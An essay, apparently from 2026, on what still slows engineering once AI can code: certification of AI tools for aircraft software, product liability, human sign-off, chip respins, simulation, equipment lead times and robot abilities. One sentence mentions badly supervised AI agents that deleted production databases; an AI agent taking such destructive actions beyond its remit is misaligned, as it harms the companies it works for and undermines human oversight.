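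Removing the verification is harder, and how hard depends on what the tool could get wrong:

- A tool that writes Level A code which nobody reviews could put a fault into the aircraft. It must meet 76 objectives, including many about its own development.
- A tool that only checks code could miss a fault but not create one. Most such tools must meet 14 objectives, and the company need not show how anyone developed the tool.
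- A checking tool faces a stricter level if the company uses it on Level A or B software to justify skipping other steps as well.

Even under the lighter rules, which treat the tool as a black box, a company using an AI reviewer must define what the tool does and show that it does it reliably. That is straightforward for a program that records which lines a test has run, but much harder for a language model that is supposed to detect any way code departs from its requirements. The FAA also expects a new analysis when a company changes a tool it has already qualified, and AI companies replace their models every few months.

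A more promising route is to leave the AI unqualified and qualify a small, stable program that checks its output, such as a checker for formal proofs. DO-330 includes guidance on using a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one. The AI's maker could then change it as often as they liked. This would work well for checking output against precise low-level requirements, but not for judging whether the requirements are sensible.

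Regulators may also struggle to decide what would count as equivalent to a human check. Holloway and Graydon report that the committee behind DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all its objectives were necessary, but often disagreed about why. A company that wants to replace a human check with an AI must argue that the AI serves the same purpose, which is difficult if experts disagree about what that purpose is.

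Cars have a similar standard, ISO 26262, which also calls for evidence about a tool that replaces manual work when nobody reviews the output, as Rapita Systems explains. The main difference is that American carmakers certify their own compliance with federal safety rules and need no approval before they sell a car, so a manufacturer that trusts an AI reviewer can start using it and bear the risk of a recall. A heart pump, by contrast, needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, American law has let the FDA approve planned changes in advance, so a manufacturer may not need to file a new application for each software update.

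### Does liability require a human?

For most other products, the main legal pressure comes after something goes wrong. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and it expressly covers software and AI (LexBlog, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, 2025). According to the law firm Reed Smith, a missing security update can count as a defect, and a company cannot escape liability through its contracts.

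The directive has been in force since December 8, 2024, but it applies only to products that reach the market on or after December 9, 2026. Member states have until that date to write it into national law. In September 2026, Baird (2026) counted three that had done so and twelve more with draft legislation. If a country misses the deadline, its courts will generally have to keep applying the old national law to disputes between consumers and companies, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as possible.

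The directive does not require a human engineer. A manufacturer can be a company or a person, and its liability depends on whether the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect, not on whether anybody read the code. If an AI alone designs a heart pump that injures a patient, the company pays just as it would for a human mistake.

Liability gives companies a reason to employ reviewers as long as the reviews reduce expected claims by more than they cost. If a $2,000 review lowers the chance of a $10 million claim from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 5,000, it reduces the expected loss by $3,000 and is worthwhile. If better AI lowers the original chance to 1 in 20,000, the expected loss is only $500, so even a perfect review would cost more than it saved.

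Negligence rules could protect the reviewer's job for longer than strict liability would. A company accused of negligence can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care, and skipping human review looks careless as long as most of the industry has people review important code. Under strict liability, careful review is no defence if the product was defective.

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) also excludes many ordinary software failures. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss. The 900 customers whom the shop charged twice would have to rely on other law, such as contract law, which the directive leaves in place.

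### Keeping people accountable by choice

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that societies can choose to keep humans accountable through norms, law and policy, even if AI no longer needs their help. They consider this a more resilient way to control AI's effects than slowing its development. In their view, the engineer of the future will resemble a crane operator, who supervises and controls the machine that does the lifting. They add that liability law and industry-specific rules already provide most of the necessary barriers.

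That last claim fits aircraft much better than software in general. The same essay describes software engineering as having very few regulatory barriers, and a company with no human reviewers can satisfy liability requirements, as the pump example shows. So for most software, societies have not yet made the choice Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor object that paying people to supervise AI will cost too much. If one company's engineers spend a day on each approval and its rival's spend a minute, the rival releases sooner and charges less, at least until something goes badly wrong. Both companies can still claim that a person approved every change. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that cases of badly supervised agents, such as those that deleted production databases, attract attention because they are rare. But the two also call the lack of data on poor supervision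 one of the most critical gaps in our knowledge, so they have little evidence that it is rare.

Amazon's outages in March 2026 offer some evidence for both sides. After several failures of its shopping site, the company reportedly planned to require a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). Amazon says it introduced no such rule, that AI-written code caused none of the incidents, and that only one involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice from an outdated internal wiki.

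Internal documents suggest that Amazon did tighten its checks for a time, whatever the exact rule. NDTV describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for critical systems. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* quotes a senior executive who called the new friction temporary and promised "deterministic and agentic safeguards" as a more lasting solution. So managers relied on human checks when they lost confidence in their systems, but planned to return that work to machines. Some failures happened because a rule requiring two people to authorise each change was missing or had been bypassed, which supports the critics.

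Requiring a signature doesn't guarantee that the signer has checked anything, as the American mortgage crisis showed. The law required the person signing a foreclosure document to know the facts. But in testimony that became public in 2010, an employee of the lender GMAC Mortgage described signing about 10,000 of these documents a month, or roughly one a minute, without checking most of them. In 2012 the five largest mortgage companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement over this and other abuses.

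Human accountability seems achievable, but requiring only a signature probably won't secure it. The signer needs enough time to review the work, the power to refuse and something to lose. Regulators could test whether signers have enough time by planting faults in a sample of changes and counting how many they catch. The rule must also apply to every competitor, as airline crew rules do, or careful companies will be at a disadvantage.

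### How long comparable rules took to change

| Rule | Start of pressure for change | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every moving vehicle needs a driver (Vienna Convention on Road Traffic) | Google begins its self-driving car project, 2009 | Amendment allowing automated driving takes effect, 2022 | 13 years |
| Paid rides need a driver (California) | State law on autonomous vehicles, 2012 | First permit for paid rides with nobody at the wheel, 2022 | 10 years |
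| DO-178B, the previous airborne software standard | Approval of a committee to revise it, 2004 | FAA recognises DO-178C, 2013 | 9 years |
| EU product liability rules of 1985 | Proposal for a new directive, 2022 | New rules apply, 2026 | 4 years |
| Separate FDA review of significant updates to AI-based medical devices | FDA discussion paper, 2019 | Law allows advance approval of planned changes, 2022 | 3 years |
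| US airliners need two pilots | First automatic landing with passengers, 1965 | Still in force in 2026 | Over 60 years |

These times include more than legal delay. Self-driving cars weren't ready for paid service in 2012, and airline pilots do much besides landing. The times also depend on the starting dates chosen. Counted from the previous version, the airborne software standard took about 20 years to change and the EU's liability rules about 40. Regulators can also withdraw permission. California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, which had received the first such permit for paid rides, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023.

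A company can drop its own approval rules much faster. Amazon planned its reset to last 90 days. For ordinary software, companies could well drop human sign-off within a year or two of a superhuman coder arriving, unless customers or insurers insist on it.

Qualified tools might take over checking airborne code against precise requirements within five to ten years, because DO-330 already allows it. People will probably keep approving the requirements and the aircraft's overall safety for longer, perhaps ten to twenty years. Engineers in these fields can still contribute the authority to stop a release and, as long as the AI lacks it, knowledge of how earlier products failed.

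Licensing laws could outlast all of these. Every American state has its own licensing laws, and licensed engineers have an interest in keeping them. The public may also want somebody to answer for a collapsed bridge, even if AI designs safer ones. These laws would seriously slow engineering only if the number of designs grew much faster than the number of people entitled to seal them, and if construction kept up with the designs.

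## Physical products: prototypes, testing, manufacture and construction

After an engineer approves the drawings for a bridge, somebody still has to build the bridge. A programmer who changes a software module can often try the new version a minute later, at almost no cost. But a team that changes a chip may have to buy a new set of masks, the patterned plates used to print circuits onto silicon, and then wait months for the result. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts the price of a mask set for a 2-nanometre chip at over $30 million.

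Simulation lets engineers find many mistakes before they build anything, but every simulation leaves something out, and detailed ones are slow. Chip designers use emulators, large machines that imitate a chip's circuits at about 50 million clock ticks a second (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026, *The EDA Primer*). Ordinary simulation software is about 1,000 times slower. For a chip meant to run at 2 billion ticks a second, ten minutes of real operation take almost seven hours on an emulator and about nine months in software. Some faults appear only after a longer run than a simulation can cover.

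Mistakes also cost more to correct, because a software update cannot move a misplaced wire on a chip. Engineers can work around some faults by changing the chip's built-in software, or switch off a defective part and sell the chip at a lower price. Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* therefore slightly overstates the problem when it warns that hardware has no "patch later".

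### A chip from specification to volume production

Engineers start from a specification and write register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what the circuit should do at each tick of its clock. Verifying the design takes roughly half of project time, according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*. Software then turns the code into a layout of gates and wires. After the final checks, the company sends the layout to the factory, a milestone called tape-out. Krishna, Krishna and Chin, whose company Verkor develops AI agents that design chips, say in *Design Conductor* (2026) that a leading-edge chip usually costs well over $400 million and takes 18 to 36 months.

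Each silicon wafer goes through thousands of steps in the factory, which Wong and colleagues estimate take two to four months. A company can save several weeks by paying for priority, but it can't shorten the wait any further.

When the first chips arrive, engineers mount them on test boards, switch them on and look for faults, a stage called bring-up. They also run chips at high temperature, typically for 72 to 168 hours, to find those that would fail early. For chips used in cars and aircraft, this test can take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If engineers find a serious fault, they correct the design and have the factory make the chip again, which is called a respin. A small correction may change only the wiring layers, but a large one usually requires a new mask set and another round of verification.

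The table shows a simplified schedule in months. It assumes two years of design, which is within Verkor's range, and factory times consistent with those given by Wong and colleagues. The times for bring-up and correcting a fault are rough assumptions.

| Stage | Today | With instant design | What the stage still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and verification | 24 | 0 | Someone to choose the product and approve the tape-out |
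| Making the first chips | 3 | 3 | Time |
| Bring-up and testing | 3 | 3 | Hands in the laboratory, and time |
| Making chips for sale | 4 | 4 | Time and factory capacity |
| **Total without a respin** | **34** | **10** | |
| Correcting the fault | 2 | 0 | Approval of the new design |
| Making the chips again | 3 | 3 | Time |
| Testing them again | 2 | 2 | Hands in the laboratory, and time |
| **Total with one respin** | **41** | **15** | |

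Instant design makes the project 3.4 times as fast without a respin, but only 2.7 times as fast with one. If design originally took 18 months, the figures would be 2.8 and 2.3, and if it took 36 months, 4.6 and 3.5.

Avoiding the respin also becomes more valuable as design gets faster, saving 17% of the time today but a third once design is instant. An AI that gets the chip right at the first attempt would then be worth much more than one that designs it a little faster.

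### OpenAI's Jalapeño chip

A real project suggests that ten months after tape-out may be optimistic. OpenAI and Broadcom (2026) announced Jalapeño, a chip for running language models, in June 2026. OpenAI's engineers used its own models throughout. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* that they went from the first RTL code to tape-out in nine months, compared with the usual 18 to 24.

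The nine months leave out earlier work. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out, which would put it around autumn 2025. According to Business Today's *OpenAI reveals how Jalapeño Chip performs, wider deployment coming in 2027*, the chips began coming online in May 2026, and OpenAI planned to start using them in its data centres by the end of the year and deploy them more widely in 2027.

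So more than a year passed between tape-out and the planned first use, longer than the nine months that AI had helped to shorten. Waiting for the factory took up only part of this time, because OpenAI also made a second version of the chip, which reportedly does up to 25% more work per watt than the first. A company can choose a respin to improve a chip that already works.

### How often the first version fails

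In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported first-silicon success, meaning the first version was good enough to go into production. The figure in 2024 was 14.4%. With 320 people in this group, the 2026 figure has a sampling error of only two or three points either way.

Older surveys found rates of around 30%, but the drop since then may be partly an artefact. In 2024 the organisers stopped recruiting from industry mailing lists and began using a sample provider, so they advise caution when comparing exact values from before and after that year (Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*). The 2026 respondents also include many people who work on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right. Some respins are also expected, and a Synopsys executive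 says in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four.

How much AI could help depends on why chips fail. Logic errors are still a major cause of respins, and the Synopsys executive read the 2024 survey as showing that 70% of respins come from design errors after changes to the specification. AI should be good at preventing these, since it can recheck a whole design whenever a requirement changes. Clarke reports in *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* that projects using formal verification had fewer respins in the 2024 survey.

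Other causes look harder to remove. Clarke reports a rising share of errors related to reliability and to yield, the proportion of usable chips on a wafer. Both reliability and yield depend partly on how the factory's process behaves, which designers know only through the factory's models and measurements. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* points out that a product can also fail when hardware, software and power supply interact under real conditions, even if every block is correct and every formal proof passes.

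AI was already common in chip verification by 2026. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of participants reported using it beyond pilot projects, although this includes older machine-learning methods. Only 9% had integrated it broadly, which may be why it has not yet reversed the decline in first-silicon success. But chips are also getting more complicated, and easier design will probably encourage companies to attempt even more difficult ones.

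### AI design agents in 2026

The most complete demonstrations come from companies that sell the agents, and the companies report the figures for their own designs. In December 2025, Verkor's agent turned a 219-word list of requirements for a simple processor into a finished layout in 12 hours. The processor would be about as fast as a cheap Intel laptop chip from 2011. Verkor has not manufactured it and could not without changing the design, because the agent designed it for an academic model of a 7-nanometre process that no factory runs.

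The agent still misunderstood some basics of hardware. It once reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would make the circuit faster, as if the circuit executed them one after another. Such errors showed up in the design software's timing reports, so they wasted time and computing but did not end up in the result.

By May 2026, Krishna and colleagues had given a new version of the agent a much larger task. It designed an accelerator for language models, including the architecture, in 80 hours from a published algorithm and a page of instructions. It laid out the design for an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. While working, it found and corrected a bug in its own circuit for computing exponentials. But Verkor had few simulation servers, so the full-system test used a context of only 64 tokens, though real conversations often run to thousands.

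Architect Labs announced in August that its AI had designed and verified an accelerator in under two weeks from a specification by two human architects. This accelerator also runs on an FPGA. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports that in November another AI-designed processor reached 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional core. The ratio was 3.83 on the 15 workloads that AI had not tuned, and all of these tests were simulations.

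Independent results are less impressive. *Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on taking a small open-source processor from RTL code to a finished layout with commercial design software. Extra instructions about chip design helped the agents understand individual steps but did not make them reliable over the whole job. Many failures came from commands that did not suit the software's version or mode. These are mostly coding problems, and a superhuman coder should have little trouble with them.

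The big suppliers of design software report large gains too. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) collects their claims:

- Cadence says agents cut a typical verification loop from five weeks to less than a day.
- Synopsys reports that going from a specification to verified code is twice as fast, and up to five times in select cases.
- Fujitsu, a Synopsys customer, reports productivity gains of 10% to 30% in writing RTL code.

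The largest claimed gains are for a single repeated task, and the gains shrink as the task gets closer to a whole job. Layout is particularly hard to speed up, because one run of the software can take days to weeks however quickly an agent decides what to try next. Faster computers and better algorithms can shorten these runs, but "instant design" remains an idealisation. Verkor itself expects agents to bring the most complex chips to tape-out in 3 to 6 months. In the schedule above, that would make a project without a respin 2.1 to 2.6 times as fast.

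*Towards a Fully AI-Native EDA Stack*, a talk at the DAC conference in July 2026, argued that infrastructure, integration and trust now hold agents back more than the models' capability. Capability still seems to matter, since the speakers' own agents found the cause of a fault and a fix at the first attempt only 70% of the time. Verkor describes human review as the major bottleneck, and the only remedy it has found is for designers to think through the main constraints before the agent starts. At Synopsys, human engineers will keep the crucial approvals.

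High manufacturing costs give companies a good reason to keep these reviewers longer than software teams do. Suppose a final review costs $100,000 and a respin costs $30 million. The reviews pay for themselves if one in 300 prevents a respin, even without counting the months saved.

AI will probably do most chip design work within a year or two of a superhuman coder's arrival, because RTL code and its tests are so similar to software. Experienced engineers may keep improving the final review for perhaps three to five years after that. Companies will want to see several generations of chips that only AI has checked, and each generation takes about a year to manufacture and prove in use.

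### Aircraft and engines

A chip can show most of its faults within weeks, whereas an aircraft has to survive decades of use. Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that AI could address perhaps 30% of what slows commercial aviation. By Amdahl's law, even perfect AI would then make progress only about 1.4 times faster, because companies would still have to build prototypes, run thousands of hours of tests and set up production lines. Duraisamy calls this analysis simplistic and admits that the proportions could change. The most likely change is that simulation replaces some of the tests.

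Computer simulation has already replaced many physical tests. Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767 (in service from 1982) but only 11 for the 787 (in service from 2011), because computers could by then reject most of the weaker designs. Less testing did not make the 787 a faster project overall. It took more than seven years from launch to service, compared with about four for the 767, largely because of problems with a new supply chain and with assembling the aircraft.

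Running the tests may take up only a small part of the time needed to develop a jet engine. General Electric first ran its GE9X, the engine for Boeing's 777X, in 2016 and received American certification for it in September 2020. In between, nine test engines ran for a total of just under 5,000 hours, which one engine running day and night would complete in seven months. Most of the remaining time presumably went into building the engines, fitting sensors, taking the engines apart after tests and redesigning parts. AI can shorten the redesign, and robots might eventually do some of the workshop jobs, so such a programme need not take four years.

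Engineers can also speed up a test or run it while customers already use the product. Boeing tested a complete 787 airframe for metal fatigue and similar damage by bending and pressurising it through 165,000 simulated flights in about five years. An airliner making three flights a day would take 150 years to fly that many. The 787 entered service about four years before the test ended, which American rules allow as long as no aircraft has made more than half as many flights as the test airframe. People still had to look for cracks and maintain the rig during the test.

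### When to trust a simulation

The Airbus A380 illustrates both how simulation can replace a physical test and the risk of relying on it. Regulations require a wing to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. In 2006, Airbus loaded a test wing until it broke, at about 1.45 times that load. The company added some 30 kg of reinforcement and showed by analysis, rather than by breaking a second wing, that the design was now strong enough. Engineers could do this because the failed test had let them correct their model against a real fracture.

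In 2012, however, inspectors began to find cracks in brackets inside the wings of A380s that had been flying for only a few years. The causes were the choice of aluminium alloy and stresses from assembly. A model of overall strength will not reveal a problem like this unless somebody has thought to include it.

Manufacturing faults are even harder to simulate. In 2023 the engine maker Pratt & Whitney announced that contamination in a metal powder could cause cracks in engine discs, and airlines had to ground hundreds of aircraft for inspections. Simulating the engine as designed would not have revealed the problem, because the design assumed clean metal.

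Running more simulations will soon require very little human labour. Synopsys expects to make a platform with seven specialised agents for chip design generally available by the end of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). Agents could run simulations of wings and engines in much the same way, but evidence that the results are right will be scarce.

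The best evidence that a simulation is reliable would be a record of predictions that engineers wrote down before each test, with margins of error. By the same statistical rule that applies to AI checkers, 60 predictions without a serious miss would show with 95% confidence that the simulation fails less than 5% of the time. This holds only for products similar to those in the record, so accurate predictions for aluminium wings would be little reason to trust the simulation on a wing made of a new composite.

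Manufacturers can collect 60 results quickly for small samples of material and reasonably quickly for joints and brackets, but collecting 60 for complete wings would take the whole industry decades. Simulation will therefore replace tests of single parts before it replaces tests of whole aircraft. The last physical tests it replaces should be those meant to find problems nobody has thought of, because a long record of correct predictions is weak evidence about such problems.

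The months a chip spends in the factory will probably limit chipmaking for at least ten years after AI surpasses people at software, since shortening them means changing a process with thousands of steps. The number of respins could fall within two or three years. In aviation, simulation might replace most tests that compare designs within about five years, and many full-scale tests within ten to twenty. A new kind of product with no test record would need physical testing from scratch, however capable the AI.

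### Factories and power equipment

The lead time of a product is the wait between ordering it and having it working. For large equipment, this is often several years, though making the equipment may take little of that time. In 2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks. GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, began 2026 with orders and reservations for about 83 gigawatts of turbines. It planned to raise production to about 20 gigawatts a year, and at that rate the backlog alone would take about four years to fill.

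| What a company needs | Example | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre in an existing building | xAI's Colossus in Memphis, 2024 | 4 months |
| A large power transformer | Average in 2025 | 2.5 years |
| A gas turbine | GE Vernova's backlog at the start of 2026 | 4 years |
| A factory for advanced chips | TSMC's first in Arizona, 2021 to 2024 | 3.5 years |
| A factory for memory chips | Micron's in New York, begun in January 2026 | 4 years or more |

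A turbine or a transformer takes months to build, but customers spend most of their wait queued behind earlier orders. That queue can shrink much faster than the time needed to run a wear test or make a chip, if manufacturers expand or customers find substitutes. But expansion takes skilled workers, special parts such as turbine blades that only a few foundries can cast, and confidence that demand will last. Turbine makers expanded during a boom around 2000 and then saw orders collapse, which makes them wary of expanding again.

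The Colossus data centre shows how much delay a determined buyer can avoid. The AI company xAI moved into an empty factory and had 100,000 AI chips running after 122 days. It brought in mobile gas turbines because the local grid could not yet supply enough power. Empty factories and mobile turbines are in limited supply, and neighbours objected to the pollution. Still, the project suggests that the usual two or three years for a large data centre is far longer than the physical minimum.

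### The memory shortage

Memory chip factories take years to build, so supply can lag behind demand from AI. Krishna and colleagues already described memory as in short supply in May 2026.

The shortage affects even chips that AI companies design for themselves. Jalapeño needs large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, which Broadcom buys from SK Hynix and Samsung. Broadcom's chief executive said that surging demand for memory reduces its profit on custom chips (TechCentral's *OpenAI and Broadcom build a chip to rival Nvidia's Blackwell*). An AI that designed ten such chips in a week would not increase the supply of memory for them.

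Better software can reduce how much memory AI systems need, however. Verkor's accelerator uses a Google algorithm, TurboQuant, to compress a language model's working memory of the conversation so far by a factor of 4.3. If this working memory takes up half of a system's total, the system would need only 62% as much memory as before. Engineers could roll out such a change in weeks, while a new memory factory takes years to build. The savings may not last, because companies may run more conversations if each one needs less memory.

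Most stages of construction still need people to choose the site, negotiate with neighbours and the grid operator, pour concrete, or install and adjust the machines. AI can take over the planning and much of the paperwork soon after it can do the design, which might save months. Automating the manual jobs depends on robots, and shortening the queues for equipment depends on how much manufacturers are willing to invest. For ordinary data centres, construction might stop being the main limit within three to seven years of a superhuman coder's arrival. For chip factories and power plants, ten to fifteen years is more likely, because their builders need equipment from other factories that would have to expand first.

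## Manual work and the progress of robots

Some engineering work is physical, such as mounting a new chip on a test board or bolting a transformer to its foundation. AI can do this work only by controlling a robot, and being good at software doesn't guarantee being good at that. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had programmed a robot dog about 20 times as fast as the previous year's best human team, which had help from an older Claude model. *Anthropic's Project Fetch* (Backlist, 2026) notes that the dog still failed to fetch the ball.

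### What makes manual tasks hard for robots

| Task | What a technician does | Main difficulty for a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Probing a circuit board | Holds a thin probe on one pin while reading a meter | Precision and touch: a small slip can short two pins |
| Assembling a prototype | Fits parts and routes cables that nobody has put together before | A long sequence with no earlier examples to learn from |
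| Repairing a machine | Opens it, finds the worn part and frees a rusted bolt | Variety: every fault is a little different |
| Inspecting a site | Walks or climbs to the right place and looks | Getting there, since the task involves little handling |

A technician can feel whether a rusted bolt is starting to turn or about to break. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the roboticist Benjie Holson says that touch sensors are far less advanced than cameras, more expensive and more delicate. But cameras can replace touch more often than Holson expected. A robot from the company Physical Intelligence spreads peanut butter without a force sensor by watching how far the knife sinks into the bread.

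The developer of RLDX-1, a robot model that uses touch, argues that no amount of extra training can supply information the sensors never recorded (Robots and Startups' *RLDX-1 beats Pi 0.5 and Groot 1.6 on SOTA dexterity benchmarks*). Both views seem right for different tasks. A camera can show soft bread giving way, but not how firmly a bolt has seized inside a housing.

Variety in objects and places is probably a bigger problem for robots than touch. In a February 2026 review of robots' abilities, Epoch AI calls transfer to new objects and places the main bottleneck, because most demonstrations show a robot trained for one task in one setting. Le Fil Robotique's *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) reports a test of a model trained on 50,000 hours of video of people using their hands, in which success fell from 92% in tidy scenes to 69% in randomised ones. Holson estimates that each step towards more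 general ability takes about ten times as much data.

Long jobs, such as assembling a prototype, can take days and also require a robot to remember what it has done. Physical Intelligence's latest model could remember up to 15 minutes, according to Understanding AI (2026), a newsletter that interviewed many roboticists.

### Reliability over many steps

If a robot completes each step of a job with probability p, and cannot correct its mistakes, it completes all n steps with probability

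pⁿ

A robot that succeeds at each step 99% of the time finishes a 100-step job only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90% of the time. To finish a 1,000-step job as often, it needs 99.99% per step.

Robots can complete long tasks more often if they notice and correct their errors. If a robot that is 99% reliable at each step detects and corrects nine of every ten mistakes, only one step in 1,000 fails for good, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. This only works for mistakes the robot can undo, such as dropping a screw, and not for ones like destroying a chip with a short circuit.

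A robot can also ask for help. In a trial at a commercial laundry in early 2026, a robot running Physical Intelligence's software worked on its own 92% of the time (RoboHorizon, *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials*, 2026). One person could in theory look after 12 such robots, but in practice several would sometimes need help at once.

High reliability takes a long time to demonstrate. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one step in 1,000 fails takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure, as it does for AI code checkers. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a start-up that needed a day and a half to run 160 trials on six robots. At that pace, 3,000 trials would take four weeks. More robots would shorten this, as would simulation if it were accurate enough.

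### What robots could do in 2026

Epoch AI examined 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. For each, it looked for the best robot of any shape and assessed reliability, speed, cost and transfer, then assigned one of five levels of readiness. These six are the closest to engineering work:

| Task | Best evidence | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting pipes and cables under water | Several years of commercial use | In production |
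| Picking varied goods in a warehouse | Over 99% reliability, according to roboticists | In production |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | 95% accuracy, about four times slower than a worker | Works in the laboratory |
| Connecting cables inside a PC | Robots have only used ports that are easy to reach | Significant limits in the laboratory |
| Inserting keys and other small objects | Three to five times slower than a person, with no transfer shown | Significant limits in the laboratory |
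| Assembling unfamiliar flat-pack furniture | A robot positions the planks and a person does the screwing | Early research |

Inspection comes first because a robot can be ten centimetres off its path without harm. Warehouse picking works because companies can arrange the warehouse around the robot. Robots can make up for much of their slowness by working longer hours. A robot that takes three times as long as a person on each task but works 20 hours a day does 83% of what a person does in eight hours.

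Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives very different success rates for robots on two simulated benchmarks. On RLBench, which has 18 short tasks such as stacking objects, the best method succeeded 89.4% of the time after seeing 100 demonstrations of each task. On BEHAVIOR-1K, which uses long household activities, the best team completed only 12.4%. The report's highlights present the 12.4% as success at real household tasks, but because both benchmarks are simulations, the difference between simulation and reality can't explain the gap.

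Much of the gap may come from the length of the jobs. A robot that succeeds at 89.4% of short tasks would complete about 12% of jobs made up of 19 such tasks. If so, modest gains on each short task could raise the household score very quickly.

Holson's challenges show that robots can improve quickly and still be slow and unreliable. In September 2025 he published 15 tasks, including opening doors, peeling an orange and turning a sock inside out, and expected the hardest to take a year or more. Physical Intelligence did most of them within about three and a half months (Understanding AI counts 10, Scientific American 11). But its robot succeeded only 52% of the time and usually took four to ten times as long as a person. People had to guide the robot through 176 successful examples to teach it the sock task.

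Holson released a harder set in January 2026, with tasks such as hammering a nail and catching an egg. More than seven months later, Understanding AI had found no announced solution to any of them. Holson now thinks useful home robots are at least six years away, whereas before the first results he thought they were at least 15 years away.

### General AI models as robot controllers

Most robots in these tests ran specialised models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. A newer approach gives control to a general model such as Claude. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this approach at Anthropic on simulated arms, humanoids and four-legged robots, and on one real robot dog.

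In a simulated kitchen, general models had to direct a robot arm step by step to carry out instructions such as putting a plate on the stove, and they succeeded in 0% to 5.5% of attempts. MolmoAct, a specialised model, scored 86% on the same benchmark, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. When the general models supervised MolmoAct, they did much better than alone but worse than MolmoAct did unsupervised, because they overrode it too often. However, on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all, Claude Mythos Preview solved a significant portion.

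Two details matter for how long these limits might last. First, the simulation paused while each model was thinking. Balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, and the models managed fewer than one every two seconds. Second, simple tools made a large difference. A cursor that reported the object and distance at a chosen point raised Mythos Preview's success from 6% to 32% on a subset of tasks, so part of its trouble was locating objects.

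The July figures were soon out of date. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and in tests by the company Robocurve it placed a block in a bowl in 95% of attempts, compared with 5% for Claude Fable 5. Astra still paused for seconds between movements and was weaker at precise handling than at tasks that required knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. On November 9, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark for controlling two arms, far above many specialised models (ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*).

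The testing company Artificial Analysis published another benchmark on November 25. Nine general models wrote code to direct a simulated humanoid through ten household and industrial jobs, while a separate program kept it balanced. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 attempts. Grasping was the persistent problem. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine models earned full marks for walking through a warehouse, but none got any laundry into a washing machine, and together they put five dishes in the rack in 90 attempts.

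Laurente-Ticong also describes a Robocurve experiment in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. With the model and arms unchanged, new control software let Astra send several commands without waiting for another answer from the model. Success rose from 5 of 10 attempts to all 10, the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the computing cost per attempt fell from $164 to $13. A superhuman coder would probably find many more improvements of this kind, but the robot was still much slower than a person, who could stand the bottles up in seconds.

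### The case for slow progress

Understanding AI expects the remaining problems to take many years, perhaps decades, to solve. Robots have nothing comparable to the text on the internet to learn from, so companies pay people to produce examples. ChinaTalk reports that one Chinese company, Maniformer, pays about $12 for each usable hour of housework recorded with special grippers and has collected over a million hours since February 2026.

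At that rate, a million hours cost $12 million and 100 million hours would cost $1.2 billion, which the largest AI companies could afford. So a lack of data seems unlikely to hold robots back for decades, unless recordings like these leave out something essential, such as touch.

Progress in hardware may be harder to speed up. The Unitree G1, a common humanoid, can work for 5 to 15 minutes before it needs about 10 minutes to cool down. The best robot hands at the main robot-learning conference in November cost $50,000 each. The magnets in robot motors come mostly from China, and in July American regulators restricted imports of new Chinese humanoids and parts.

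Some faults also appear only after long use. Robots from Agility Robotics began to fall over when they crouched, because a circuit board in the leg had flexed over thousands of steps until a cable lost contact. AI could help engineers diagnose such a fault, but somebody has to run the robots long enough for the fault to appear.

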